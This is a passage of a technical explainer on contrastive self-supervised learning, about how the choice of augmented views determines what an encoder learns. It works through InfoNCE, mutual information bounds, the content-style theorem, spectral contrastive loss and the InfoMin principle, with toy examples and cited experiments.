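# How the choice of augmented views determines what cross-view agreement learns

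## Views, agreement and invariance

Cross-view agreement is a signal for training machine-learning models without labels. A program makes two altered versions of the same input, such as two crops of one photograph, and training adjusts the model until its outputs for the two match. Each version is a *view*, the random transformation that produces it is an *augmentation*, and two views of one input form a *positive pair*. The only supervision is the fact that both views came from the same input.

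The model is an *encoder*, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's *representation*. A good representation makes later tasks easy. Given the right couple of thousand numbers, even a very simple classifier can tell dogs from cats. *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) describes cross-view agreement methods as the dominant approach to learning from unlabelled images, with uses ranging from 3D medical scans to matching pictures with text. A similar idea is used with language models, where the views are rewordings of a statement and agreement means giving the same answer to each.

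### One training step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents a simple version of the procedure, called SimCLR. For each image in a batch, the program draws two augmentations at random from a fixed family (cropping, colour distortion and blur) and applies them to produce two views. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a second, smaller network compresses each representation into a shorter vector. The program then measures the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and adjusts the weights of both networks to increase it. It repeats this for the next batch with fresh augmentations. After training, the researchers discard the small network and keep the encoder.

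An encoder trained only for agreement can reach zero loss by giving every image the same output, as Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) pointed out in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. Training therefore needs an extra term that keeps the outputs for different images apart, either by comparing each view with *negative examples*, which are views of other images, or by penalising outputs that bunch together.

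Almpanakis and Kreshuk write the general recipe as a sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t_1,t_2}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\big(f(t_1(x)),\, f(t_2(x))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(P_f)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ is an image, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two augmentations. The first term is the average mismatch between the outputs for the two views. In the second term, $P_f$ is the distribution of all the outputs, $\mathcal{R}$ penalizes too little spread in that distribution, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

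One such penalty comes from Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*. They take each coordinate of the output, compute its standard deviation over a batch, and add a cost whenever that falls below 1. A further cost on correlations keeps the encoder from writing the same thing into every coordinate. Losses with negative examples look rather different on paper, but Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that they come to the same division of labour as the number of negatives grows. One part pulls positive pairs together and the other spreads the outputs evenly over the surface of a sphere. (A few methods, BYOL and SimSiam among them, have no explicit spread term and rely on an asymmetry between two copies of the network. In 2021 Bardes and colleagues still described how these avoid collapse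 as not fully understood.)

The spread term depends only on how the outputs are distributed. It separates the outputs of different images but doesn't specify which features should distinguish them, such as the animal, the brightness or the background texture. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved this for an idealised setting in which images consist of independent, evenly distributed features. They showed that for any feature, some encoder discards it completely and another separates its values cleanly, and both reach the lowest possible loss.

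*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which two representations have the same contrastive loss, 4.939, but differ in classification accuracy. The inputs are strings of plus and minus ones, the correct label depends on the first few entries, and the augmentations shrink all the other entries by a random factor. A linear classifier gets every label right with one representation and 50% right, the same as chance, with the other.

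### InfoNCE

The usual loss with negative examples is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It turns agreement into a classification task in which the model is given one view and must pick its true partner from a set that also contains negative examples.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(v_1,\,v_2)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(v_1,\,u_j)/\tau}}\right]$$

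- $v_1$ is the first view and $v_2$ its true partner, the other half of the positive pair.
- $u_1, \dots, u_K$ are the $K$ candidates in the line-up: $v_2$ itself and $K-1$ views of other inputs.
- $s$ is the similarity of the encoder's outputs for two views, for example the cosine from the training step.
- $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive constant. The smaller it is, the more a slight lead in similarity counts.
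- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of the pair and the line-up.

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If the encoder has collapsed, all candidates score the same, the fraction is $1/K$ and the loss is $\log K$, so the trivial solution no longer minimizes the loss. SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch instead of sampling them separately. A batch of 8,192 images gives 16,384 views, so each positive pair has the 16,382 views of other images as negatives.

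The loss depends only on which things are paired, so the views don't have to be augmentations. For speech, van den Oord and colleagues used the past of a recording as one view and a moment slightly later as the other.

### What the views have in common

A view can help to pick out its partner only if the one carries some information about the other. The standard measure of this is *mutual information*:

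$$I(v_1;v_2) = \sum_{v_1,v_2} p(v_1,v_2)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v_1 \mid v_2)}{p(v_1)} = H(v_1) - H(v_1 \mid v_2)$$

The entropy $H(v_1)$ is the uncertainty about the first view, and $H(v_1 \mid v_2)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the second view is known. The difference is the *shared information*, which is zero exactly when the views are independent. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.

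In a simple example, a picture shows a square or a circle in red or blue, with shape and colour each chosen by a separate fair coin flip. The picture therefore contains one bit of shape and one bit of colour. If the augmentation leaves the picture unchanged, both views are identical. Seeing the second removes all uncertainty about the first, so the views share $2 - 0 = 2$ bits. If the augmentation instead recolours each view at random, with a separate fair coin flip for each, the second view still reveals the first view's shape but not its colour. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the views share $2 - 1 = 1$ bit, the shape. Each view still has a colour, but the two colours are now independent.

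On recoloured pairs, an output that depended on colour would differ between the two views about half the time, and the loss would penalise it. An output that depends on shape agrees between the views and also helps the encoder tell the true partner from the negatives. If the program leaves the pictures unchanged, colour works as well as shape for both purposes.

The toy example also illustrates how InfoNCE relates to mutual information. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that $\log K$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the views. With recoloured views and $K = 2$, the candidates are the true partner and one negative. Half of the time the negative has the other shape, and the best possible model identifies the partner with no loss. The other half of the time both candidates have the same shape, so the model can do no better than chance and its loss is one bit.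 The average loss is half a bit, which gives a bound of 0.5 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. For untouched pictures the bound is 0.75 bits and the true value is 2 bits. With 256 candidates, both bounds are within a hundredth of a bit of the true values.

Views of real images may share far more than two bits, so the gap can be large. The bound can never exceed $\log K$, however much information the views share. This is one reason Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They built a more accurate estimator and found that training with it gave no better representations. Mutual information is therefore best treated as a measure of the information a pair of views makes available, which can differ from how much an encoder learns. A low loss also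 doesn't show how useful the learned representation will be.

### Invariance and the later task

An encoder is *invariant* to colour if its output stays the same when the colour changes. More generally, an encoder $f$ is invariant to a transformation $t$ if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives a definition that also covers properties no simple transformation describes. A representation $z$ is invariant to a random quantity $n$ if $I(z;n) = 0$, meaning that $z$ carries no information about $n$.

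Whether invariance helps depends on the *downstream task*, the job somebody eventually uses the representation for, which is often one nobody had in mind during training. Achille and Soatto call $n$ a *nuisance* for a task $y$ if it affects the data but carries no information about the answer, $I(y;n) = 0$. If the task is to sort the toy pictures into squares and circles, colour is a nuisance, and an encoder that ignores it loses nothing the task needs. The same encoder is useless for sorting them into red and blue, where shape is the nuisance.

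The standard test of a representation is *linear evaluation*. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its outputs with labelled examples, and measure accuracy on new ones. A linear classifier can do little more than compute weighted sums of its inputs, so a high score is due to the encoder. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, matching a standard network trained on the labels from the start.

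A low score is harder to interpret. When van den Oord and colleagues tested their speech representation on recognising phones, the elementary sounds of speech, a linear classifier got 64.6% right, and a classifier with one extra layer got 72.5% from the same frozen representation. The representation therefore held some information that a weighted sum could not extract. But if an encoder in the toy picture is fully invariant to colour, its output is the same for red and blue, and no classifier can do better than 50% on colour.

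### Where the pairs come from

Experiments by Hadsell and colleagues already showed how strongly the choice of pairs affects what a network learns. They took images of handwritten fours and nines, added copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels in either direction, and trained a network to place similar images close together on a flat map. When they counted only each image and its five nearest neighbours by pixel distance as similar, the map split into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. Then they added pairs that joined every digit to its own shifted copies and to those of its neighbours. The clusters by position vanished, and all the shifted versions of a digit fell into the same small region. The images were the same both times. Only the pairs had changed, and the researchers added the new ones because they knew that shifting a digit does not change which digit it is.

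Hadsell and colleagues called this "prior knowledge", and Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, a survey of more recent methods, uses the same phrase for the choice of augmentations. Such knowledge is easy to have about digits, but it is less clear what should count for photographs in general. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, ask "which viewing conditions should we be invariant to?" and note that a representation invariant to the time of day is no use for classifying images by the time of day. They observe that in practice people use domain knowledge to design views that alter the input but preserve whatever the task depends on. That works well when the designer knows the task. But the appeal of training without labels is that one encoder should serve many tasks, including some that nobody has thought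 of yet, and the augmentations have to be fixed before any of those tasks arrives. It is then unclear who decides what the views have in common, and based on what knowledge.

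## What two views share and what the training objective can see

The choice of augmentations determines how often any two views appear together in training, which we write as the joint distribution $p(v_1,v_2)$. Given unlimited data and an encoder flexible enough to reach the optimum, the best InfoNCE score depends on the images and the augmentations only through $p(v_1,v_2)$. This makes precise the idea that agreement can reward only what the views have in common. It is hard to say how much this implies about a real network, because real networks are less flexible than that and because very different encoders can reach the same lowest loss.

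### The best possible score

Let $u_1,\dots,u_K$ be the InfoNCE line-up for the view $v_1$. If $u_i$ is the true partner, it came from $p(\cdot\mid v_1)$, and every other candidate came from the general pool $p(\cdot)$. Van den Oord and colleagues weighed the $K$ possibilities against each other with Bayes' rule:

$$P(u_i \text{ is the partner}) = \frac{p(u_i\mid v_1)/p(u_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(u_j\mid v_1)/p(u_j)}$$

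The model's own probability has the same form, with $e^{s(v_1,u_i)/\tau}$ in place of each ratio. The loss is lowest when the two agree, which means

$$\frac{s^*(v_1,v_2)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(v_2\mid v_1)}{p(v_2)} + c(v_1)$$

The term $c(v_1)$ can be anything, since it multiplies every candidate's entry by the same factor and cancels. Ryu and colleagues see this as another reason not to estimate mutual information from a trained score. The number of negatives does not change the optimum.

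The ratio is how often $v_2$ appears as a partner of $v_1$, divided by how often it appears in general. In the toy pictures with random recolouring, it is 2 when the two views have the same shape and 0 when they don't, whatever their colours. If the program leaves the pictures unchanged, the ratio is 4 for two identical pictures and 0 for any other pair.

The joint distribution itself comes from two ingredients:

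$$p(v_1,v_2) = \sum_x p(x)\,A(v_1\mid x)\,A(v_2\mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the frequency of image $x$, and $A(v\mid x)$ is the probability that the augmentation turns $x$ into $v$. The formula includes no labels or downstream task. Swapping the words "shape" and "colour" throughout the toy example leaves the mathematics unchanged, so nothing in the loss makes either property more interesting than the other.

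### Unrewarded or discarded

Training on the recoloured pictures doesn't reward colour. Whether the encoder discards colour is a separate question, and people often run the two together.

For one common set-up, a short argument shows that the outputs must drop it. Let the same encoder handle both views, let the score be the dot product of the two outputs, and suppose that every pair of views has some chance of occurring, so that the best score is finite and the encoder can reach it. Take two views that differ only in colour, with outputs $f$ and $f'$. Both must score the same against every possible partner, so $f-f'$ is perpendicular to every output the encoder produces. That includes $f$ and $f'$, so the difference is perpendicular to itself, and only the zero vector is. (The free term $c(v_1)$ doesn't spoil this. A symmetric score forces it to be equal for views that have the same partners.)

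The argument covers only the outputs that enter the loss. In SimCLR those come from a small second network that is discarded after training, and the representation beneath it may still contain colour. The argument also assumes an exact optimum, but an encoder with a merely low loss can still fail badly. *ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two random coordinates, where the sign of the first is the label and the augmentation multiplies the second by a random number. However small the required mismatch between views, some encoder achieves it and still classifies much worse under one multiplier than under another. The loss averages over augmentations, so the encoder can be badly wrong on multipliers that rarely occur. The paper proposes penalising the two views of an image that lie farthest apart, instead of the average pair.

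In practice a good deal does get lost. Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, reconstructed pictures of digits and clothes from the representations that SimCLR and VICReg had learned, and details such as orientation had gone. Their own method also trains the model to reconstruct each view, and it did better on tasks that need such details, by 14.8% on the face dataset CelebA. So training puts no pressure on the encoder to keep what the views don't share, and usually some pressure to drop it. (The literature calls an encoder sufficient if it keeps everything the best score needs, and minimal sufficient if it keeps nothing more.)

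### The content-style theorem

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out conditions under which an encoder ends up with exactly the shared part. They suppose that hidden variables generate each image. Some of these, the *content* $c$, are the same in both views. The rest, the *style* $s$, may change. The assumptions are:

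1. The process that turns $(c,s)$ into an image is smooth and invertible, so each image has exactly one content and one style.
2. The hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur. They need not be independent, and content may even cause style.
3. The augmentation never touches content. It picks a random subset of the style variables and gives them new values. Every style variable has some chance of being in the subset, and the new values can land anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old ones.

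The encoder's output has as many coordinates as there are content variables, $n_c$, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\big\|^2 - H\big(f(x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the augmented version of $x$ and the entropy $H$ plays the part of the spread term. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The theorem is that any smooth encoder at the minimum computes an invertible function of $c$. Its output contains all of the content and nothing else.

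The proof first constructs an encoder that is optimal on both terms. This encoder ignores style, so the views match perfectly, and it spreads content evenly over the cube, which maximizes entropy. Any other encoder at the minimum must therefore also match the views perfectly and spread its outputs evenly. If its output depended on style at some point, a small change of style near that point would alter the output. By the third assumption, the augmentation makes such changes with positive probability, so the views would sometimes disagree. The output therefore can't depend on style. Finally, the proof shows that an encoder that depends only on content and fills the cube evenly can't map two different contents to the same output.

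Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with five content and five style variables, mixed by a random neural network. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE and tried to predict the hidden variables from its output. They could predict content almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the fraction of variance explained) between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four versions of the experiment. For style, $R^2$ was 0.07 in the simplest version but 0.80 when style depended on content. Some of that is unavoidable, because content then partly predicts style.

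When the encoder had fewer than $n_c$ output coordinates, it learned a mixture of the content variables, and when it had more, it used the extra ones to encode style, since that raises the entropy. In these simulations the new style values lay near the old ones, so two views did share some information about style. The theorem distinguishes only between features that never change across views and features that sometimes do. Mutual information is a matter of degree, and a feature that changes slightly, or in one pair out of a thousand, is still mostly shared.

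Under this definition, something the designer cares about counts as style if an augmentation changes it. *Data Augmentations Go Beyond Encoding Invariances* (Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) gives the example of brain scans, where a crop can cut out the tumour. A designer would call the tumour content, but the definition makes it style because it doesn't survive in every view, and the encoder the theorem describes has removed it. The theorem's assumptions still hold, since "content" in this theory means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn about medical imaging for this reason.

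The assumptions do fail in other cases. The same researchers rendered images of seven kinds of object (a teapot, a hare, a dragon and so on) with known position, rotation and colours. When they made views by rotating the object inside the renderer, a linear classifier on the learned representation identified the object's class every time. When they instead turned the finished image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, accuracy fell to 33%, where guessing gives 14%. Neither kind of rotation changes the object's class, so class should have counted as content both times. But turning the whole image changes the object's position and rotation together, and the two changes depend on each other, which may violate the third assumption. It also produces images that the renderer never would. The encoder had learned other properties that stay constant, including the background colour, which it encoded almost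 perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.99).

### Features that survive by degrees

Real augmentations damage most features a little and some a lot, so a useful theory has to treat damage as a matter of degree. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) does this by treating the joint distribution as a graph. Every possible view is a node, and the weight of the edge between two nodes is $p(v,v')$, the probability that the program produces this pair from one image. Two slightly different crops of one cat image therefore have a much heavier edge than a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog, whose edge weight is practically zero.

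Their loss is a close relative of InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(v)^\top f(v^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(v)^\top f(v^-)\big)^2\big]$$

Here $v^+$ is the partner of $v$ and $v^-$ is an independently drawn view. The first term pulls partners together, and the second pushes the outputs for unrelated views towards being perpendicular. Up to a constant, the loss equals

$$\sum_{v,v'}\left(\frac{p(v,v')}{\sqrt{p(v)\,p(v')}} - \sqrt{p(v)\,p(v')}\;f(v)^\top f(v')\right)^2$$

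as one can check by multiplying out the square. The fraction on the left is an entry of a fixed matrix, the *normalised adjacency matrix* of the graph. Training looks for the best approximation to that matrix that an encoder with $k$ output coordinates can provide. A classical theorem of linear algebra gives the answer. The best approximation uses the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where an eigenvector is here a feature, meaning one number for each view, and its eigenvalue measures how well the feature survives from one view to the other. The dot product $f(v)^\top f(v')$ ends up approximating $p(v,v')/(p(v)p(v'))$, which is the ratio from the optimal InfoNCE score without the logarithm.

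The toy pictures make this concrete. Suppose that each view flips the shape with probability $e$ and, separately, flips the colour with probability $d$. Code the shape as $+1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle. One round of flipping shrinks the average of this number by a factor of $(1-e)-e = 1-2e$. The two views flip independently, so the correlation between their shapes is $(1-2e)^2$, and this is the eigenvalue for shape. Colour works the same way. There are four possible pictures and so four eigenvectors:

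| Feature | Eigenvalue | $e=0.05$, $d=0.3$ | $e=0.3$, $d=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (same for every picture) | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | $(1-2e)^2$ | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Colour | $(1-2d)^2$ | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Shape times colour | $(1-2e)^2(1-2d)^2$ | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The constant function always has the largest eigenvalue but carries no information, and centring the outputs removes it. A one-dimensional representation then learns shape when $e=0.05$ and $d=0.3$. The remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues the representation leaves out, about 0.04, whereas learning colour would leave an error of 0.67. If the two flip probabilities are swapped, the same encoder, trained on the same pictures with the same loss, learns colour.

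With a second output dimension, the encoder learns both shape and colour, but at different scales. In the first setting, the outputs are $\pm 0.9$ for shape and $\pm 0.4$ for colour (the square roots of the eigenvalues). A linear classifier can undo the scaling, so neither feature is lost. The views in this setting also share more information about shape (0.55 bits) than about colour (0.02 bits). The recolouring example is the case $d=0.5$, where the colour eigenvalue is zero.

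HaoChen and colleagues used this picture to derive a guarantee for linear evaluation. Suppose one can predict an image's class from a single view with error at most $\alpha$. (In the toy's first setting, $\alpha$ is 0.05 for shape and 0.3 for colour.) Suppose also that the graph has a limited number of clusters, and that splitting any of them further would cut at least a fraction $\rho$ of the edges. Then an encoder with more than twice as many output coordinates as there are clusters has a classification error of at most order $\alpha/\rho^2$, up to logarithmic factors. A cluster can contain two French bulldogs that look nothing alike, because a chain of intermediate bulldogs connects them, each sharing possible views with the next. The classes of the later task can be any grouping of whole clusters. In experiments, representations trained with this loss matched or beat several standard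 methods in linear evaluation.

### What the architecture decides

The results so far concern the best encoder among all possible ones. Saunshi and colleagues objected that such results can't explain why contrastive learning succeeds, because useless encoders may also reach the lowest loss. HaoChen and colleagues' result requires views of different images to overlap. If every view reveals which image it came from, the graph splits into one disconnected component per image. Each component adds an eigenvalue of 1, so thousands of eigenvectors tie for the encoder's few hundred dimensions. Saunshi and colleagues proved that shuffling any encoder's outputs among the images can then produce another encoder whose loss is no higher but whose accuracy on a balanced two-class task is close to 50%.

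Their strings of plus and minus ones show how this happens. Shrinking the irrelevant entries looks like a sensible way to play them down, but it leaves their signs alone, so both views still contain the entire original string. In the terms of the joint distribution, the augmentation has removed nothing, and an encoder that computes signs can fill its output with irrelevant entries at no cost. What training produced depended on the network:

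| Trained encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

(Weight decay is a mild penalty on large weights.) The encoder with the worst loss has the best accuracy. A linear encoder can't compute a sign, so what it computes from the shrunken entries differs between views, and it does better relying on the entries that stay fixed. The augmentation is therefore informative for linear encoders, though nearly useless for unrestricted ones.

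To check whether this also happens with real images, Saunshi and colleagues ran two tests on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. They first took 5,000 photographs from a single category and trained a network to tell from an augmented view which photograph it came from. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time, so views of different photographs hardly overlap. This result is consistent with the account of HaoChen and colleagues, who also describe the graph for a finite set of training images as nearly empty. Their chains run through the vast number of possible images that nobody has photographed, so a test with 5,000 images can't settle whether those chains exist.

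In the second test, which is harder to dispute, the researchers added a few pseudorandom pixels to each photograph so that every view identified its source. Two recent architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, used the pixels to reach a much lower loss, but their accuracy on the categories dropped to near chance. A ResNet, which slides small filters across the image, did not use the pixels and ended with a much higher loss, but it classified well. All these measurements were on unseen data, so overfitting to the training images doesn't explain the results. Even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations, where the three architectures behaved alike, the researchers could train a slightly modified ResNet adversarially to reach a low loss with poor accuracy.

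They found the same fragility in text. On news articles, with views made, for example, by deleting 30% of the words, an encoder that only records which words occur reached about 90% accuracy in every version of the experiment. Transformers often achieved a low loss without a correspondingly high accuracy.

None of this contradicts the result about the optimal score. The pseudorandom pixels are shared information, and the encoders that learned them were doing what the loss rewards. The objection is to the converse, that an encoder with a low loss must have learned the shared features one had in mind. For that, the augmentations have to be right for the particular architecture and optimiser. (Trained networks also pick up some shared features at the expense of others, which is a subject of its own.)

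### Filters derived from the augmentations

If augmentations and architecture both matter, it would be useful to fix both and calculate what the network learns. Torralba and Weiss (2026) did this for a very simple convolutional network in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*. They were puzzled that cropping, colour changes and blur have so little to do with recognising objects. A representation built by hand to ignore changes of colour and contrast isn't much good for recognition. More surprisingly, earlier work had obtained useful representations by contrastive training on images of pure noise.

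Their network applies a set of filters to the image, squares the results, averages each over the whole image and takes weighted sums of the averages. They assume only that the data are *stationary*, meaning that the statistics are the same everywhere in the image. Any image is a sum of waves, and in large stationary images the strengths of the different waves are nearly independent of one another. The optimal filters are pure waves under this assumption and with a spread term that matches InfoNCE's when the outputs follow a bell curve. Each output then measures how much of certain spatial frequencies, fine or coarse, the image contains.

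With easy augmentations (crops that wrap around the edges, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes frequencies above a cut-off), the network can match the two views perfectly using any frequencies below the cut-off. Again, a huge number of solutions meet the training objective equally well, and Torralba and Weiss see no reason why one picked from among them should help with recognition.

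Noise in the views breaks the tie. For each frequency $k$, define

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\text{average squared change in the power at } k \text{ under augmentation}}{\text{variance of the power at } k \text{ across images}}$$

A low $\lambda_k$ means that the frequency distinguishes images well compared with how much the augmentation disturbs it. (In the toy, the corresponding ratio between two views is 0.38 for shape, with its flip probability of 0.05, and 1.68 for colour.) A procedure called *waterfilling* gives the optimal weights. It starts with no weight on any frequency and repeatedly adds a small amount where that lowers the loss most, until the budget runs out. Each addition to a frequency lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the procedure spreads to other frequencies, but it usually stops before reaching all of them. The network ends up measuring a subset of the frequencies,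 each scaled so that it varies equally across images. Torralba and Weiss call this *partial whitening*. In photographs the coarse frequencies are the strongest. Noise harms strong frequencies least, but the spread term favours weak ones, so the network ends up measuring frequencies in the middle of the range.

They then trained such networks on three sets of photographs and six sets of synthetic images, and the filters did converge to waves, even when the two views were identical, with no augmentation. The waves therefore come from the architecture, the spread term and the statistics of images, while the augmentations influence which frequencies the network selects and how strongly it weights them. The theory also accounts for the success with noise. Training on synthetic images helped most with CIFAR-10 when their mix of frequencies was close to that of the real photographs.

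As a control, Torralba and Weiss applied partial whitening directly, using a standard linear method that involves no contrastive training and is not invariant to most of the transformations. For most augmentations, this method did about as well at recognition as the trained network. They conclude that augmentations may work less by teaching invariance than by guiding the network to a kind of representation that vision researchers had already recommended.

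Practitioners, however, use stronger augmentations, which also vary the size and proportions of the crop and distort colours nonlinearly. With these, the filters became localised patches instead of waves, and the representation captured more than partial whitening. The theory therefore describes the simple augmentations well, but not the ones that produce the best results. It also covers only a shallow network, whose accuracy is far below the state of the art.

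### Working backwards from a representation

Feigin and colleagues proved that for any desired representation, such as the last layer of a trained network, there is an augmentation that makes cross-view agreement produce it. Their proof covers simplified versions of VICReg and of Barlow Twins, a similar method that decorrelates the coordinates of the output. The augmentation needs only a single transformation, applied to each input half of the time.

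In the VICReg construction, the encoder is linear in a large set of fixed features, and the target representation corresponds to a small subspace of that feature space. The transformation projects each input onto this subspace. Agreement between an input and its projection, combined with a preference for the smallest possible weights, restricts the encoder to the subspace, and the spread term ensures that it uses every direction there. The learned representation then equals the target up to an invertible linear map and a shift, which a linear classifier can undo.

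The proof requires a target without redundant dimensions and features that distinguish all the training inputs. Under those conditions, the choice of augmentation can determine the entire representation of the training data. But the projection depends on the features. When Feigin and colleagues computed augmentations for handwritten digits, using a pretrained ResNet's outputs as the target, different feature sets required visibly different distortions of the same digits. An augmentation that yields a given representation in one architecture may therefore yield a different one in another, which is consistent with what Saunshi and colleagues found.

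The theorem has limits as a recipe. It guarantees the match only on the training inputs. The transformation acts on features, and there may be no image whose features equal the projected ones, so the distorted digits are approximations. Computing the transformation also requires already having the target representation of every training input.

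## How much information the views should share: the InfoMin principle

Feigin and colleagues' theorem provides an augmentation for almost any target representation, but it does not help choose the target. Tian and colleagues choose it based on the downstream task. According to their *InfoMin principle*, the best views share only the information the task needs. They prove this for ideal encoders, and in most of their experiments accuracy rises and then falls as the views share less information. Other researchers have found the same pattern. It is less clear that mutual information explains it, and the principle gives little guidance when the task is unknown.

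### The proposition and its proof

An encoder $f_1$ is *sufficient* if its output keeps all the information in its input view $v_1$ about the other view $v_2$, so that $I(f_1(v_1);v_2) = I(v_1;v_2)$. It is *minimal sufficient* if, among all sufficient encoders, it keeps the least information about $v_1$, measured by $I(f_1(v_1);v_1)$. A representation of an image $x$ is *optimal* for a task with label $y$ if it keeps all the information in $x$ about $y$ and as little else as possible.

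The proposition is that, for minimal sufficient encoders, the best views for the task are

$$(v_1^*,v_2^*) = \arg\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

and that training on them gives an optimal representation. The constraint means that each view, taken alone, still reveals everything the image does about the label. The argument goes as follows.

1. Both views come from $x$, so together they can't reveal more than $I(x;y)$ about the label. Each already reveals that much alone. Once one view is known, the other therefore adds nothing about the label: $I(y;v_2\mid v_1)=0$, and the same with the views swapped.
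2. Because of this, $I(v_1;v_2)=I(v_2;v_1,y)$, and the chain rule splits the right-hand side into $I(v_2;y)+I(v_1;v_2\mid y)$. The first part equals $I(x;y)$ and the second can't be negative. The views must therefore share at least $I(x;y)$, and they share exactly that when they are independent given the label.
3. Suppose a sufficient encoder gives two different views, $v_1$ and $v_1'$, the same output. Then both must have the same distribution of partners. Pick a partner $v_2$ that both can have. By step 1, the label probabilities given $v_1$ equal those given $v_2$, which in turn equal those given $v_1'$. Merging the two views loses nothing about the label.
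4. The encoder's output therefore holds at least $I(x;y)$ of information about its input. If the views share only the label, an encoder that outputs just the label is sufficient and holds exactly that much, so a minimal encoder can't hold more. If the views share anything else, a sufficient encoder has to keep that too.

Only the last step needs the overlap to be as small as possible. Any views that satisfy the constraint preserve the label, and the minimisation gets rid of the rest. (The minimum in step 2 is within reach when the image settles the label. If labellers get one toy picture in ten wrong, the picture carries only about 0.53 bits about the label, but each view must still show the shape, so the views share a full bit.)

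### Three regimes

Tian and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the views share less than $I(x;y)$, the encoder is *missing information*. If they share exactly the label information, they are at the *sweet spot*. If they share more, the representation contains *excess noise*. In the toy pictures, where shape and colour are one bit each, the regime depends on the task:

| Augmentation | Shared information | Task: name the shape | Task: name the colour |
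|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | Excess (colour) | Excess (shape) |
| Recolour each view at random | 1 bit, the shape | Sweet spot | Label information lost |
| Redraw each view's shape at random | 1 bit, the colour | Label information lost | Sweet spot |
| Both | 0 bits | Label information lost | Label information lost |

The views in the second and third rows share the same amount of information but give opposite results, so the amount alone doesn't determine whether views are good. Tian and colleagues therefore describe their curve as an upper bound on performance, and views that share noise instead of signal fall below it.

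Excess information can hurt a classifier that has few labelled examples. With enough examples, it can ignore an irrelevant property such as colour. But if its only examples are two red squares and two blue circles, they don't show whether the labels refer to shape or colour. If the representation contains only shape, the same four examples are enough. Excess information can also do harm during the representation's training. In one of their experiments with synthetic videos, the representation captured a shared background at the expense of the digits.

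### Looking for the peak

In the first experiment, each pair consisted of two 64-by-64-pixel patches from one high-resolution photograph, the second shifted diagonally from the first. At a shift of 64 pixels the patches touch at a corner, and at 384 they lie far apart. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on these pairs and tested it by linear evaluation on CIFAR-10 and a similar benchmark, STL-10. They estimated the shared information with $I_{\text{NCE}}$, which is $\log K$ minus the trained encoder's loss. As the patches moved apart, this estimate fell, while accuracy rose to a peak at a shift of 128 pixels on both datasets and then declined.

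Next they split each photograph by colour channel, using one channel as the first view and the other two as the second. The channels are strongly correlated in the usual red-green-blue format, and less so in formats such as YDbDr that separate brightness from colour. Across formats, a lower $I_{\text{NCE}}$ went with higher accuracy in classifying images and in outlining the objects in indoor scenes. None of these formats reduced the shared information enough for accuracy to fall.

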